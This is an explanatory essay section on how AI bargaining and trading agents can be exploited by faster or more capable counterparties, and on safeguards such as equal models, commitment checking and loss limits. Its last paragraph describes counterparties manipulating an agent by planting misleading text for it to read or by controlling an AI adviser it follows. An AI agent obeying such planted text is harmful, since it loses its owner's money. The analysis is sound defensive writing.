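A counterparty can also gain an advantage just by responding faster. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers, AI assistants shopped for consumers among agents that represented businesses. Every model tested strongly favored the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

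### Which of these losses are exploitation

A low price is not evidence of incoherence. Suppose the bike's owner would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. Any price in between leaves both better off. The owner gains $35 if Opus, the better bargainer, sells the bike for $65, and still gains $8 if Haiku sells it for $38.

To run a money pump, a counterparty would buy the bike from an agent for $38 in one chat and sell it back to the same agent for $65 in another. The two prices in Project Deal came from different models in separate markets, so they are not evidence that either model would have made both trades.

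Persuasion can turn ordinary bargaining into something like a money pump. A counterparty that buys the agent's bike for $38 might then convince the agent that it is a collector's item and sell it back for $65. If the story is true, the loss came from ignorance of a fact and does not count against the agent in the classical argument. But the agent has paid $27 for nothing if the story is false and it could have seen through it. Lack of information can also cause bad trades, as when one agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had.

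The bias towards first proposals comes closer to incoherence, because the order in which two offers arrive can change the choice between them. But the measured loss was a worse purchase, not a return to the starting point with less money. None of these results shows a stronger model running a Dutch book or money pump on a weaker one.

Cheng and colleagues found Dutch books in prediction markets, in pairs of bets on the same basketball game. Suppose a share in "team A wins" costs 60 cents, and a share in "team B wins or loses by one point" costs 39. Basketball games cannot end in a tie, so at least one share must pay $1, and both pay if team A wins by exactly one point. A trader who buys both for 99 cents is sure of a return of about 1 percent, which was also the median return in the cases they found. Most of these cases occurred in the last minutes of play, and none ended with both shares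 paying. Few shares were on offer at these prices, so a trader could invest only small sums.

Saguillo and colleagues describe the same kind of link between a market on who will win a state election and another on the winning margin. Spotting such a link takes attention and speed more than computing power. No single trader has to be incoherent, because different people can set the two prices.

### Safeguards

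The best-tested safeguard is to give an agent a model as capable as its counterparty's. In Project Deal, Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, while Opus buyers paid them $18.63. Some of that difference is because the items differed, but Opus buyers also paid an estimated $2.45 less for the same item.

It is harder to give both parties equally capable models when the strongest ones are not for sale, as with the model that found the 3SUM proof. Equal models may also not be enough, because in Vassilevska Williams's test, someone with Akmal's notes could have had a decisive advantage over someone using the same model without them.

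Project Deal found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain hard. Sellers who gave such instructions received about $6 more per item, mostly because they had also set higher asking prices. Buyers who gave them paid no less. The experiment didn't test whether tough instructions help a weak model against a strong one.

Owners could also approve each deal, but the fairness ratings suggest that this would do little against a better bargainer, since owners rated both models' deals alike even after seeing the results from all four markets. An owner would probably still notice an agent buying back its own bike for $27 more than it had just received.

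Software could also catch that trade by recording every commitment an agent has made and checking each new contract against the whole list before the agent signs. In tests of parts of this idea, asking a language model for related probabilities in one query made them much more coherent, and Kroer and colleagues' solver removed incoherence from linked basketball bets. Neither test involved a stronger AI system choosing contracts to get past the check. Checking every link is NP-hard, so a practical version would have to check only the common ones. Checking against existing commitments would not have stopped the 3SUM bet, because selling those shares at 5 pence contradicted nothing the agent had worked out.

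A limit on total losses works against any exploiter, however capable. It must cover all trades together, because a $10 limit on each trade still allows $10,000 in losses over a thousand trades. A separate limit for each counterparty fails if one exploiter can open several accounts. The limit must also apply to potential losses rather than spending. In Project Deal, the $100 budget restricted purchases but did not stop an agent from selling its owner's belongings too cheaply. In options trading, an agent that sells the right to buy a stock it does not own can lose an unlimited amount, because the stock's price can keep rising.

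Limits on repeated dealing matter most when each loss is small, because an automated counterparty can repeat the same trade many times. The agent could stop after a fixed total loss, or continue only with its owner's approval. None of the bargaining experiments described here compared different limits on stakes or repetition, so the case for these limits rests on arithmetic rather than trials with AI agents.

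These experiments also do not test wider gaps between buying and selling prices. Wider gaps help an agent that quotes prices to others, although it loses some honest business. An agent that has to accept other people's quotes pays for the gap. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI options traders, points out that some rarely traded options have such wide gaps that an agent can predict the market correctly and still lose money by choosing the wrong contract.

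The same study describes a counterparty that watches public prices and trades to work out what triggers an agent's orders, then prepares to take the other side of them. Keeping the agent's program secret would not prevent this. The counterparty can also write misleading text where the agent will read it, or control another AI system whose advice the agent follows.
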